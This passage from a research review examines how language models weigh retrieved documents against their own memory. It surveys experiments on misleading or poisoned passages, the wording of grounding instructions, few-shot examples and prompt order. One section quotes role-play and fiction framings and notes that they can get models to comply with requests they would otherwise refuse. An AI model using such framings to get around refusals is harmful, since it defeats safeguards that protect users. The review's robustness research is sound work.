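The results were weaker on other data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained an error, the system scored −29.1 with Llama 3.1 8B. It beat most alternatives but lost to a method (−9.5) that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions. On housing-law questions, most of which the model got wrong without help, the system with Qwen scored 2.0, against 11.4 for a model that simply read the document. Stating π can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. An operator may also have no reliable estimate of π, especially for the open web.

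### Ordinary search results

ClashEval's altered documents are deliberately bad, whereas Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, used whatever a Wikipedia search returned. They gave 11 models 1,500 questions with 5 to 100 passages each. Their no-degradation rate is the share of trials in which a model's answer with documents was at least as good as its answer without them. They also measured whether answers got worse when they added or reordered passages. All 11 models scored above 80% on each measure, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

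These scores count a question as no degradation if the model gets it wrong both with and without documents. A model that knows little therefore has few correct answers to lose, which helps explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored higher than the 70-billion one. Mistral Large lost its correct closed-book answer on about 14% of the questions, and its overall accuracy was lower with documents than without.

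The researchers compared the plain prompt with two alternatives. Asking the model to pick out the relevant passages first did not make it more robust. Asking it for an answer from memory, then putting that draft in the prompt beside the documents, consistently improved robustness. However, the draft also seemed to limit the best accuracy a model could reach with documents. This fits the result in *Three Regimes*, where models gave up famous facts less readily when their own answer was already in the conversation, since a draft can also lead a model to keep a wrong answer.

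An expanded version of the study covers newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five prompting setups. Every model scored above 75% overall. Results were weakest on questions that need long answers, where the measure for adding passages was about 0.47 out of 1.

### Small models

Retrieval can do small models more harm than good. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, identified the questions each model could answer unaided, then added passages. With ordinary search results, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters got 51–64% of those questions wrong. Even when the passages were chosen because they contained the answer, the models got 42–57% wrong. A model with 360 million parameters got all of its questions wrong, but that result is based on only 11 questions.

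The largest of these models could answer 18.5% of the questions without help. Search results destroyed 51.2% of those answers and supplied the right answer to 8.0% of the other questions. The net change in accuracy, in percentage points, was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3

With passages that contained the answer, the net change was a gain of 4.2 points.

Pandey also tried three prompts with a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 questions. Without retrieval, the model's accuracy was 19.5%. It fell to 12.0% when the prompt instructed the model to answer from the passages, and to 9.0% when the prompt included them as reference material with no instruction. The third prompt instructed the model to use the passages only if they helped and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge, and accuracy was 12.5%. That is one more correct answer than with the first prompt, so permission to ignore the passages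 recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

These models also lost answers they had remembered correctly, so reliance on memory over documents can't fully explain the results. Pandey suggests that longer prompts may dilute the models' attention to the question. The scoring probably exaggerates the damage, since an answer had to match the expected wording. A full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital counted as wrong because the expected answer was just "Canberra". Passages may encourage such longer answers. Some correct closed-book answers may also have been lucky guesses that the model would not have repeated. Pandey ran most of the models in a compressed form, but Llama 3.1 8B, tested without compression, still fell from 24.0% to 17.5% or lower with every search method, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

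### Clean, mixed and poisoned evidence

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied the share of false passages, using 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Without retrieval, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. The models then received three passages with each question and were told to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows the percentage of questions each model had answered correctly without retrieval but no longer answered correctly with the passages.

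| False passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None of three | 37.8 | 41.7 |
| One of three | 41.9 | 47.9 |
| Two of three | 45.9 | 58.3 |
| All three | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Both models lost around 40% of their correct answers even when none of the passages were false. A program had picked these passages from Wikipedia by matching words and cut each to three or four sentences, so some may not have contained the answer. GPT-4o lost 28 answers with these passages and 42 when all of them were replaced with false ones. The sample is too small for fine comparisons, and Llama's apparent improvement between two and three false passages is a difference of one question.

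Yigit-Sert also rated how assertively the models worded their wrong answers, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. For both models, the average was about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, the average with clean passages can't have been much above 0.4. Many of the wrong answers with clean passages were therefore probably hedges, such as a reply that the passages don't settle the question. With false passages, the models were more likely to state something false outright. In one case, the answer for the number of neurons in the human brain changed from 86 billion to 97 billion.

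## How the instruction to use the documents is worded

Rewriting the grounding instruction is the easiest way to try to stop a model from ignoring its documents. ClashEval compared strict and loose prompts and found that the wording affects how often GPT-4 follows a document. Later experiments compared more wordings and measured how much a strict one worsens answers when the search returns the wrong text or nothing.

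### Ten phrasings

In *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, Dinh Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested ten phrasings of the instruction on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each passage made a false claim, such as that the BBC develops macOS. The researchers kept a passage only if the model didn't give the passage's answer after reading it, so context-following was zero before they added an instruction.

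The researchers put the instruction between the passage and the question. Some phrasings were plain commands. Others used fiction or role-play, which can get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The researchers tried these because they expected a model to resist a false passage in a similar way to how it refuses a request. The table shows how Mistral answered when a passage placed Paris "in the heart of Asia". Mistral received each phrasing twice, once with and once without a request to answer in one word.

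| Instruction | One-word answer | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question based on the context. | Europe | Europe |
| Only use the context to answer. | Europe | Europe |
| You are a document question-answering system. Answer using the document above. | Europe | Europe |
| Answer strictly according to the context, even if it is false or contradicts known facts. | Asia | Asia |
| Assume everything in the context is true and answer accordingly. | Europe | Europe |
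| Ignore what you know. The context is the only source of truth. | Asia | Europe |
| The following is fiction. Within this fictional world, answer the question. | Asia | Europe |
| Role-play as an assistant in a world where the context is accurate, and answer. | Europe | Europe |
| This is a test fixture with deliberately synthetic facts. Answer per the fixture. | Europe | Europe |
| Hypothetically, if the context were accurate, what would the answer be? | Europe | Europe |

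Only the instruction that explicitly allowed for a false passage worked both times. This is a single item, and the results varied widely between models and passages. For the passages each model resisted, the next table gives the percentage on which the worst and best phrasings produced the passage's answer. The invented passages assert the false fact throughout. The web passages are real text in which the researchers who built the dataset replaced the first mention of one name.

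| Model | Invented, worst | Invented, best | Web, worst | Web, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 96.0 | 16.4 | 73.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 40.2 | 68.9 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.1 | 99.4 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

The ranking of the phrasings also changed between models. The plain instruction "Answer the question based on the context" ranked fifth of ten for Llama and last for Gemma, so a company that tunes its instruction on one model can't assume it will work as well on another.

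The researchers chose the best phrasing for each model after seeing the scores, which slightly inflates the top scores. But chance can't explain much of the spread. With Mistral's 254 invented passages, a score near 69% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap between its worst and best phrasings was 29 points. In practice, an operator doesn't know in advance which phrasing will score best.

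These percentages also cover only the passages that the models had resisted. Across all the invented passages, Llama gave the passage's answer 46% of the time with no instruction. If an instruction did not change those answers and worked on the rest at the rates in the table, Llama would give the passage's answer roughly 76% of the time with the worst phrasing and 98% with the best.

### One-word answers

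Dinh Ho and colleagues report that adding "Answer with one word only" raised context-following by 4 to 12 points, depending on the model, though their example for Gemma shows a larger gain, from 80.6% to 99.4%. Without this instruction, models often gave the passage's answer and then contradicted it. Gemma, for instance, wrote that Yerevan is the capital city of Munich, then added that this is incorrect in reality. The researchers did not count such answers as following the passage.

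Asking for a one-word answer therefore raises the score partly by leaving no room for an objection. That suits a program that needs a single value for a database, but it is a drawback for an employee asking about her leave, who would want the model to flag the handbook's figure as surprising.

Longer answers are also harder to score. With no instruction, between 71% and 98% of the models' answers contained the passage's answer, usually because the model was rejecting it. A program that only searched for that answer would have reported a high rate of context-following when the true rate was zero. The researchers instead had Claude Opus 5 read each response in full, and its scores closely matched a human check.

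### Where a good phrasing stops working

Even the best phrasing did worse on web passages, partly because some of them still contained the original answer further down. Llama gave the substitute answer 85.2% of the time when the original no longer appeared in the passage, compared with 60.8% when it did. The gap was wider for Gemma, at 76.8% and 37.0%. Kortukov and colleagues found a similar effect when a model's wrong answer appeared in a truthful document.

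Keeping the original answer can be reasonable in these cases. One passage begins by calling Lady Macbeth the Thane of Lochaber, then describes how the witches speak to Banquo and Macbeth has him murdered. A careful reader might well conclude that "Lady Macbeth" was an error and answer Banquo, as Llama did.

The instruction also had less effect on questions whose answers depended on the false fact. For example, if the BBC develops macOS, the company behind macOS was founded in 1922. Under the best phrasing, Gemma still answered 1976, the year Apple was founded. Across 95 to 98 such questions per model, the best phrasing produced answers consistent with the passage only 44–55% of the time. These questions need some outside knowledge, so phrasings that forbid it may have lowered the scores. Still, the result suggests that a model could repeat a new 16-week leave rule correctly and then calculate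 an employee's return date from the old 12 weeks.

Finally, the researchers asked the same question again later in the conversation without repeating the passage or the instruction. Among questions where the instruction had worked at first, Llama gave the passage's answer again 81% of the time, Mistral 78% and Gemma 52%.

In this experiment, all the passages that contradicted the models were false, so the results don't show how often an instruction would help a model accept a true correction.

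### Strict wording when the facts are missing

An instruction strong enough to override a model's memory also prevents the model from using that memory when the search fails. Canedo (2026) measured this in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* with a knowledge graph, a database of short facts such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". He tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 questions. He selected the facts using database queries that came with the questions, so no search was involved.

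His strict prompt told the model to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the facts it had used. His permissive prompt told it to use the information "along with your own knowledge". He scored answers by F1, which measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the expected answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer, and recall is the share of the expected words that appear in the model's answer. If the expected answer is "South Korea" and the model writes "Seoul, South Korea", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

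When the prompt stated that no facts were available, the models scored 0.035 with the strict instruction and 0.299 on the same questions without it. The paper's summary attributes the higher score to the permissive prompt, but later sections explain that this score came from a third, plainer prompt asking the model to answer to the best of its knowledge. A reworded strict prompt gave a similarly low score of 0.019.

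The strict score is low because the models followed the instruction. A model told to use only the supplied facts should decline to answer when it receives none, and F1 gives no credit for declining. Whether declining is a failure depends on the application. If the search misses the handbook's page on parental leave, a strict assistant should reply that it can't find the rule, while a permissive one might give an outdated figure from memory.

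Canedo also gave the models facts that belonged to a different question. The strict prompt scored an F1 of 0.005 and the permissive one 0.231. Almost all of the permissive score came from questions the models could already answer without any facts, where F1 was 0.551, compared with 0.006 on the rest. Permission to use memory therefore helps little with questions about a company's private documents, which the model has never seen.

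Some prompts combine the two policies. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) used an instruction to copy the answer from the context if it was there, and otherwise to give a short answer from internal knowledge. The instruction also forbade the model to say that it didn't know, so a reader couldn't tell whether an answer came from the context or from the model's internal knowledge. An operator who wants this fallback could ask the model to label any answer that didn't come from the documents.

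### A finding withdrawn

Canedo first concluded that supplying facts made the models worse at harder questions. He later retracted this finding because he had given the strict prompt to the models with facts and the plain prompt to the models without them.

The table shows F1 scores by number of hops, meaning the number of links in the database query that leads to the answer. The bottom row is calculated from differences that the paper reports.

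| Condition | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, strict prompt | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| No facts, strict prompt | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| No facts, plain prompt | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The top two rows share a prompt, and at four hops the difference between them is 0.21 − 0.06 = +0.15. The difference between the top and bottom rows is 0.21 − 0.55 = −0.34, which looks like serious harm from the facts but mostly reflects the model no longer being allowed to use its memory.

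In the corrected comparison, facts clearly helped at one, two and three hops. The four-hop result is inconclusive because it rests on 12 questions. The harder questions also came from a different dataset, and only 16 of its 43 sets of facts contained every expected answer. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the model received facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. Missing evidence therefore partly explains the low scores at three and four hops.

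Documents may still hurt, despite the retraction. On the four-hop questions, the models scored 0.425 with facts under the permissive prompt and 0.545 without facts, but the score without facts again came from the plain prompt. Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts, so it remains unclear whether the facts lowered the score.

This mistake is easy to make, because a researcher who removes the documents for a baseline will naturally also remove the sentence about using them. Canedo suspects that other evaluations share the flaw but has not surveyed them. Anyone reading a claim that retrieval helped or harmed a model should check that the tests with and without documents used the same instruction.

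### What a strict instruction costs when the facts are right

For a working system, it matters more whether a strict instruction lowers accuracy when the search succeeds. Canedo ran this comparison too, but his scoring method made the result unusable. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", while the permissive prompt allowed any format. His scoring program looked for that line first and tried to interpret the free text if it found none.

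This backup method recovered 76 answers, all from the permissive prompt. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with the backup switched on, and 0.039 higher with it switched off. Both differences were statistically significant, so testing more questions would not have resolved the contradiction. A fair test would need the same answer format in both prompts and a scoring program that reads both sets of answers equally well.

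*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using 959 multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single letter under either prompt. Each question included an option for insufficient information. One question asked for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997, which was $4.25. A model might receive that correct fact, a false statement that the 1997 wage was $5.15, or a true statement that the 1998 wage was $5.15. The last case is a common hazard in retrieval because a search can easily return a page on the right topic but for the wrong year.

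The researchers first tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters without telling them how to use the text. They then told the models to use only evidence that matched the exact subject and time of the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "insufficient information" if the evidence was missing or contradictory. The table gives average percentages. The first row covers all the questions, and the others cover only those that each model could answer correctly without any text.

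| Text supplied | Correct, no instruction | Correct, with instruction | Declined, no instruction | Declined, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98.7 | 91.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| True but off-target | 56.8 | 7.0 | 12.2 | 77.9 |
| Correct and off-target | 98.8 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct and false | 77.1 | 42.3 | 1.7 | 44.5 |

When the models had only off-target text, the instruction reduced the rate at which they chose the misleading answer from 29.3% to 15.1%, mainly because they declined to answer, as instructed. But the models could answer these questions from memory, so a user would also have lost many correct answers.

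The loss of accuracy is harder to justify when the correct text is present. The clearest comparison gives models both correct and off-target text, and excludes questions that a model got wrong under either prompt when it had only the correct text. Accuracy was 98.92% without the instruction and 94.82% with it, even though the models had the evidence and could use it.

With correct text alone, the models lost 7.4 points and hardly ever declined to answer, so most of the lost answers became wrong choices. Much of the loss came from Qwen3-8B, which got 77.9% right with the instruction, and Qwen3-14B, which got 81.3%. The other four models got between 93.0% and 99.4%. The paper doesn't explain why a model would misread a one-sentence fact after receiving this instruction. Wang and colleagues did not test the instruction's several requirements separately, so the loss can't be attributed to the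 ban on outside knowledge alone.

The models also differed greatly in how often they obeyed the instruction to decline when a correct statement and a false one contradicted each other. Gemma 3 12B declined 99.4% of the time and Qwen3-32B 7.2%. The researchers turned off the Qwen models' reasoning mode and tested no large commercial models, so the four-point loss may not apply in those settings.

### The format, order and number of facts

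Operators can also change the layout of the retrieved material. Canedo wrote the same facts in seven formats, from ordinary sentences to technical database notation. On one-hop questions, the best and worst formats differed by 0.234 in F1. On three-hop questions, the difference was only 0.036, too small to distinguish the formats.

The two formats that did badly on one-hop questions identified relationships by code, so the model had to interpret P166 as "award received". The five formats that used readable names differed by only 0.021 on one-hop questions. Readable names probably matter more than the notation, although the experiment didn't vary the two separately.

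Neither the number of facts nor their order, with the relevant ones together or in random positions, made a measurable difference. On the 77 questions common to all conditions, the scores were 0.752 with only the relevant facts, 0.737 with 25 facts and 0.730 with 50. A separate test found no meaningful change between 50 and 200. An initial comparison gave 0.591 with only the relevant facts against 0.737 with 25, but the 25-fact group had easier questions because Canedo's program skipped a size whenever a question's set of facts was already smaller than that size.

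Replacing the surrounding facts with ones about an unrelated subject changed F1 by only 0.003, as long as the relevant facts stayed in. These tests used at most 200 short statements, so they provide little evidence about long documents.

In another test, the models had to list their evidence before giving the answer instead of after it. The share of cited facts that were in the prompt rose by 0.028, but answer F1 fell by 0.021.

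### The question before or after the documents

The position of the question has a larger effect. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models with up to 9 billion parameters on four-option reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, which is about the same as with no passage.

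Ok and Lee attribute the gap to causal attention, which restricts a model to building its internal representation of each token from only the tokens before it. If the options come first, the model represents them without using the passage and can't revise those representations later. It can compare the options with the passage only at the last step, when it chooses an answer. If the passage comes first, the representation of each option can already reflect the passage.

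Several tests support this account. Older types of model that read in both directions showed a gap of 2.3 points or less. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. When the researchers put the passage first but blocked the connections from the options back to it, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. That is well below the 54.5% for the unfavourable order, so the block probably disrupted more than the step they were studying.

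The effect also appeared in a larger commercial model and in a test closer to RAG. Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. In the retrieval test, ten models received one relevant passage and four similar but unhelpful ones, and wrote their own answers. Putting the question after the passages improved F1 by 15.1 points on a 100-point scale. Causal attention explains this result less completely, because a model that sees the question first can use it when processing each passage, which should help it identify the right one.

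Putting documents last doesn't always make a model ignore them. Wang and colleagues put the text after the question and options, and it still raised average accuracy from 47.9% to 98.7%. Their texts were mostly short and stated the answer outright, while many of Ok and Lee's questions required inference from longer passages, which may explain the different results. Ok and Lee's figures fit this explanation, since the gap was 6–7 points on the two datasets with short passages and 21–25 points on the two with longer ones.

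Order also matters when documents disagree. When Wang and colleagues gave models a correct statement and a false one, the models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time if the correct statement came first and 38.1% of the time if the false one did. Both statements came after the question, so the first was also the nearest to it, and the experiment can't show whether being first or being near the question gave the advantage. Canedo found that order had no effect, but the facts in his ordering tests were not chosen to conflict. If a search engine ranks an outdated page above its replacement, a model could give the outdated answer even when both pages are retrieved.

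### Where to put the instruction

The evidence on where to put the grounding instruction is less direct. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed two conflicting instructions inside realistic material, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, a user's request and a file returned by a tool. In 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model followed the later instruction more than half the time. A model may therefore follow a request further down the prompt instead of an operator's contrary rule at the top. The experiment tested competing instructions, so it doesn't show that a single grounding instruction works better at the end.

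Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* similarly recommends putting source material first, then the main task, and restrictions last, because the model may drop restrictions that appear too early in a complex prompt. For long documents, it also recommends putting the question after the text, which agrees with Ok and Lee's results.

According to the guide, Gemini may return to its training data when the supplied text contradicts real-world facts. For such cases, Google's strict sample wording tells the model to treat the text as "the absolute limit of truth", to infer nothing from the facts in it, and to say so when the answer isn't there. Elsewhere, the same guide warns that a blanket "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic or combining details from different parts of a document. It suggests instead telling the model to calculate and deduce strictly from the text, without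 adding outside information. This second wording is better suited to a question such as how much leave an employee has left, where the handbook gives the total and the employee has already used some of it.

A more general guide, Google's *Prompt design strategies*, has a shorter example: "Answer the question using the text below. Respond with only the text provided." It puts the question before the text, contrary to the advice for Gemini 3. The guide recommends trying different phrasings and orders, which is sensible given how much Dinh Ho and colleagues' results varied between models.

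Some software sets the order of the instructions and documents in the prompt. LivePerson, which sells customer-service chat software, adds the retrieved articles at the end. If a model doesn't follow its instructions, the company suggests putting the instructions at the beginning of the prompt and summarising them briefly at the end. It cites unnamed research for this and gives no measurements.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* has sample prompts for writing style, coding and finishing long tasks, but none for restricting answers to supplied documents. It does describe a change that could affect such prompts. From GPT-6.2 onwards, one of OpenAI's developer interfaces places the text of its separate instructions field after the rest of the input. If a company keeps its grounding instruction in that field and its documents in the input, the instruction will now come after the documents. OpenAI advises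 moving reusable instructions to the start of the input so that it can store and reuse the processed text, which would put the grounding instruction back before the documents. A company that switches to GPT-6.2 or moves its instruction should test its prompt again.

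## Few-shot examples and reported opinions

An operator can also leave the grounding instruction unchanged and alter the text around it. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced two ways to do this. One presents the passage as something a person said and asks for that person's opinion. The other adds few-shot examples (solved examples that show the model how to respond) with passages that contradict common knowledge.

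### Asking for Bob's opinion

In one of their tests, a passage about the 2017 Super Bowl halftime show named Bosco as the headliner instead of Lady Gaga. The table shows three ways to ask about it, with the passage cut to one sentence. The Eiffel Tower example is only an illustration. The researchers used up to 16 examples from the same dataset as the question.

| Prompt | Text that the model receives |
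|---|---|
| Plain | Bosco headlined the show. Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? |
| Reported opinion | Bob said, "Bosco headlined the show." Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51 in Bob's opinion? |
| Contradicting example | The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Where is the Eiffel Tower? Rome. Bosco headlined the show. Who performed the halftime show at Super Bowl 51? |

GPT-3.5 answered "Lady Gaga" to the plain prompt and "Bosco" to the reported-opinion prompt. It still answered "Lady Gaga" when the question ended with "based on the given text" and when the prompt began with an instruction to read the information. The full passage also mentioned *Joanne*, a Lady Gaga album, which was some evidence against the name Bosco.

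Zhou and colleagues based the method on how people answer questions. Someone who already knows who performed can answer a question about it without reading anything, but has to listen to Bob to find out what he thinks.

However, presenting a document as someone's opinion changes what counts as a correct answer. If Bob says that Bosco performed, then "Bosco" correctly describes Bob's opinion, even if the model would otherwise confidently answer "Lady Gaga". The prompt can therefore increase context-following without making the model any more likely to treat the document as true. That is fine for a program that extracts figures from a report, but not for an employee who asks about her leave and wants to know the actual rule.

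### Ordinary examples and contradicting ones

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, using the entity-substitution method of Longpre and colleagues. They kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without a passage. The table gives the memorization ratio as a percentage. Ordinary examples had their original, true passages, while contradicting examples had edited ones.

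| Prompt | GPT-3.5, no examples | GPT-3.5, ordinary | GPT-3.5, contradicting | Llama 2, no examples | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 35.2 | 53.3 | 7.0 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 8.4 |
| "Based on the given text" | 16.6 | 41.0 | 4.9 | 26.4 | 35.9 | 7.6 |
| Instruction | 17.7 | 40.8 | 6.8 | 20.2 | 37.5 | 7.3 |
| Reported opinion | 11.0 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 16.4 | 32.4 | 6.7 |
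| Reported opinion and instruction | 9.1 | 29.3 | 3.0 | 15.1 | 27.5 | 5.2 |

Contradicting examples had the largest effect, and combining them with the reported opinion and an instruction gave the lowest ratio for both models. Adding "based on the given text" to the question had much of the same effect as the reported opinion. This suggests that attributing the text to Bob helps mainly because it changes the question. The researchers never quoted Bob and then asked the plain question, so their results can't confirm this.

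In nine of the ten comparisons, the models relied more on memory when given ordinary examples than when given none. The exception was Llama 2 with the plain prompt, which relied on memory slightly less when given examples.

A developer could easily miss this harm, because the examples also taught GPT-3.5 to answer in the expected format. Without examples, 59.0% of its answers to the plain prompt contained the substitute, but only 6.2% were the substitute alone. With ordinary examples, those figures were 43.3% and 35.1%. A developer who counted only exact matches would conclude that the examples had made the model more than five times better at following the passage.

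The second task was relation extraction, in which a model reads a text and names the relationship between two people or things in it. Here, with the plain prompt, ordinary examples lowered the memorization ratio from 22.5% to 20.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 81.6% to 69.4% for Llama 2. Contradicting examples lowered it much further, to 14.8% and 16.2%.

When Zhou and colleagues used unedited passages from Natural Questions, 90.5–93.9% of answers contained the right answer, whichever examples and prompt they used. The contradicting examples did no damage when the document was right, but they make a model more likely to repeat a document's error when it is wrong. Every edited passage in the main test was false, so a ratio of 3.0% means that GPT-3.5 gave the false answer far more often than the true one. The researchers counted this as success because they assumed that the supplied text is reliable.

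### Why true examples might hurt

A likely explanation is that an example doesn't show that the document must be read if the model can answer it from memory. Suppose a prompt contains three solved examples, each with a one-sentence passage that states the answer:

| Question | Answer in the ordinary passage | Answer in the contradicting passage | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Japan? | Tokyo | Osaka | Tokyo |
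| Who wrote *Emma*? | Jane Austen | Charles Dickens | Jane Austen |
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Paris | Rome | Paris |

The model then receives the passage about Bosco. From the examples, it could have inferred that the task is to copy the answer from the passage or to give the well-known answer. If the example passages are ordinary, both rules produce all three answers, so the examples give no reason to prefer copying. If the passages contradict the well-known answers, copying produces all three answers and recall produces none.

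This explains why ordinary examples might not help, but not why they made GPT-3.5 worse. Zhou and colleagues suggest that when the model can answer the examples without their passages, it takes the simpler route of answering from memory. Several questions with well-known answers may make the task look like a test of recall.

Fouilhé and colleagues found something similar in Pythia, an older family of open models. They placed extra text between a false statement about a capital city and the question about it. The models followed the false statement less often when the extra text was true statements about other countries' capitals. When it was unrelated text about plant cells, the larger models followed the false statement more often, with the rate rising from 29% to 93% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. The distance between the false statement and the question therefore can't explain why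 the true statements lowered the rate. This is only partial support, because the true statements weren't solved examples.

If the explanation is right, an example only needs an answer that the model couldn't have learned in training, such as the closing time of the company's Leeds office. Such examples would show the model that it has to use the document, without including false information. Zhou and colleagues did not test examples of this kind.

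### Later tests of the reported opinion

The reported-opinion prompt has had mixed results since 2023. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) tested it, combined with an instruction, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 7.9 points in 11 of 12 comparisons and fell by 0.9 points in the other. With Llama, errors from relying on memory fell by an average of 6.0 points on two datasets, but errors from misreading the passage rose by 2.8 points. When the passages agreed with the model's memory, accuracy changed by a point or less.

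*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports larger effects in both directions. On single-step questions from ConFiQA, a dataset with altered passages, the same prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match score from 49.0% to 67.4% and Qwen3 8B's from 64.2% to 69.2%. On FaithEval, Llama's score fell from 53.1% to 15.1% and Qwen's from 23.8% to 13.9%.

In *FaithfulRAG*, by contrast, the prompt raised Llama's accuracy on FaithEval from 63.3% to 68.1%. Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. *FaithfulRAG* accepts any response that contains the expected answer, while an exact-match test rejects a sentence such as "In Bob's opinion, it is Bosco". But the same prompt also raised exact-match scores on ConFiQA, so scoring is probably not the whole explanation.

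The prompt might also help a model decline to answer when the answer is missing. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 113 multiple-choice questions about recent news, including 50 that the retrieved documents didn't answer. Each question had an "I don't know" option. GPT-3.5 chose "I don't know" on 30.6% of the unanswerable questions with the plain prompt and 83.3% with the reported-opinion prompt.

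Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025), in *Know Or Not*, found no such benefit with GPT-4o. They had a language model write 331 questions and answers from documents on Singapore government policies. Before searching the collection for each question, they removed the entry that answered it, so GPT-4o should have declined every time. It declined 40.2% of questions with a basic prompt, 38.4% with the reported opinion and 60.7% with a strict instruction to rely only on the supplied text. The basic prompt already told the model to point out when it found no relevant information, which may have left less room for the reported opinion to help. The strict instruction was the better choice for an assistant that must not guess, though the model still answered about four in ten questions.

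### Examples in a retrieval pipeline

Park, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with In-Context Learning*, tested few-shot examples in prompts that gave the model five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passages didn't contain the answer. Each example came from SQuAD and had one short passage that contained its answer. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that each model handled correctly.

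| Model | Questions | No examples | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Answerable | 58.8 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Unanswerable | 35.6 | 36.7 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Answerable | 67.3 | 66.0 | 67.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Unanswerable | 31.1 | 39.8 | 42.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Answerable | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Unanswerable | 45.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 62.5 |

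The examples helped most on unanswerable questions, even though no example showed a model declining to answer. This may be consistent with the harm that Zhou and colleagues found, because Park and colleagues tested whether models noticed a missing answer, not whether they accepted one that contradicted their memory. SQuAD questions also often depend on details of their passages, so a model may be less able to answer the examples from memory.

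More examples did not always help. Qwen and GPT-3.5 recognised fewer unanswerable questions with five examples than with three.

Choosing examples that resembled the current question worked better than choosing them at random. With three examples, GPT-3.5's overall accuracy was 48.8% when they were similar and 44.9% when they were random, and Llama's was 56.8% and 54.2%. The benefit came mainly from answerable questions. GPT-3.5 recognised slightly more unanswerable questions with random examples (70.0%) than with similar ones (67.3%).

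Examples can also make a model decline too often. In the news test by Zhou and colleagues, adding three examples to the plain prompt raised Llama 2's score on unanswerable questions from 14.3% to 69.4% but lowered its score on answerable questions from 88.7% to 56.5%. GPT-3.5 improved on the unanswerable questions without doing worse on the answerable ones. An operator who adds such examples should therefore test the model on both kinds of question.

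### Examples of conflicting documents

Park and colleagues also inserted a false passage among the search results and told the models to reply "conflict" if the documents disagreed. The models needed more specific examples to recognise these conflicts. The table shows the percentage of conflicts that each model recognised on Natural Questions when given five ordinary examples, and when given three ordinary examples and two that showed conflicting passages.

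| Model | No examples | Five ordinary | Three ordinary, two conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 10.7 | 24.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 8.8 | 16.6 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7 | 23.7 | 31.6 |

The mixture beat the ordinary examples for all three models, whose accuracy on questions without a conflict fell by less than two points. However, even Llama missed almost two-thirds of the conflicts. GPT-3.5 also wrongly replied "conflict" on 17.1% of the questions where the researchers had not inserted a false passage, and on 20.8% after they added three ordinary examples.

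The conflicting examples always came last, next to the real question, so their position may have contributed to the improvement. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing only the order of the examples raised or lowered accuracy by about 15% on reasoning tasks. Those tasks did not involve retrieved documents, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a RAG system.

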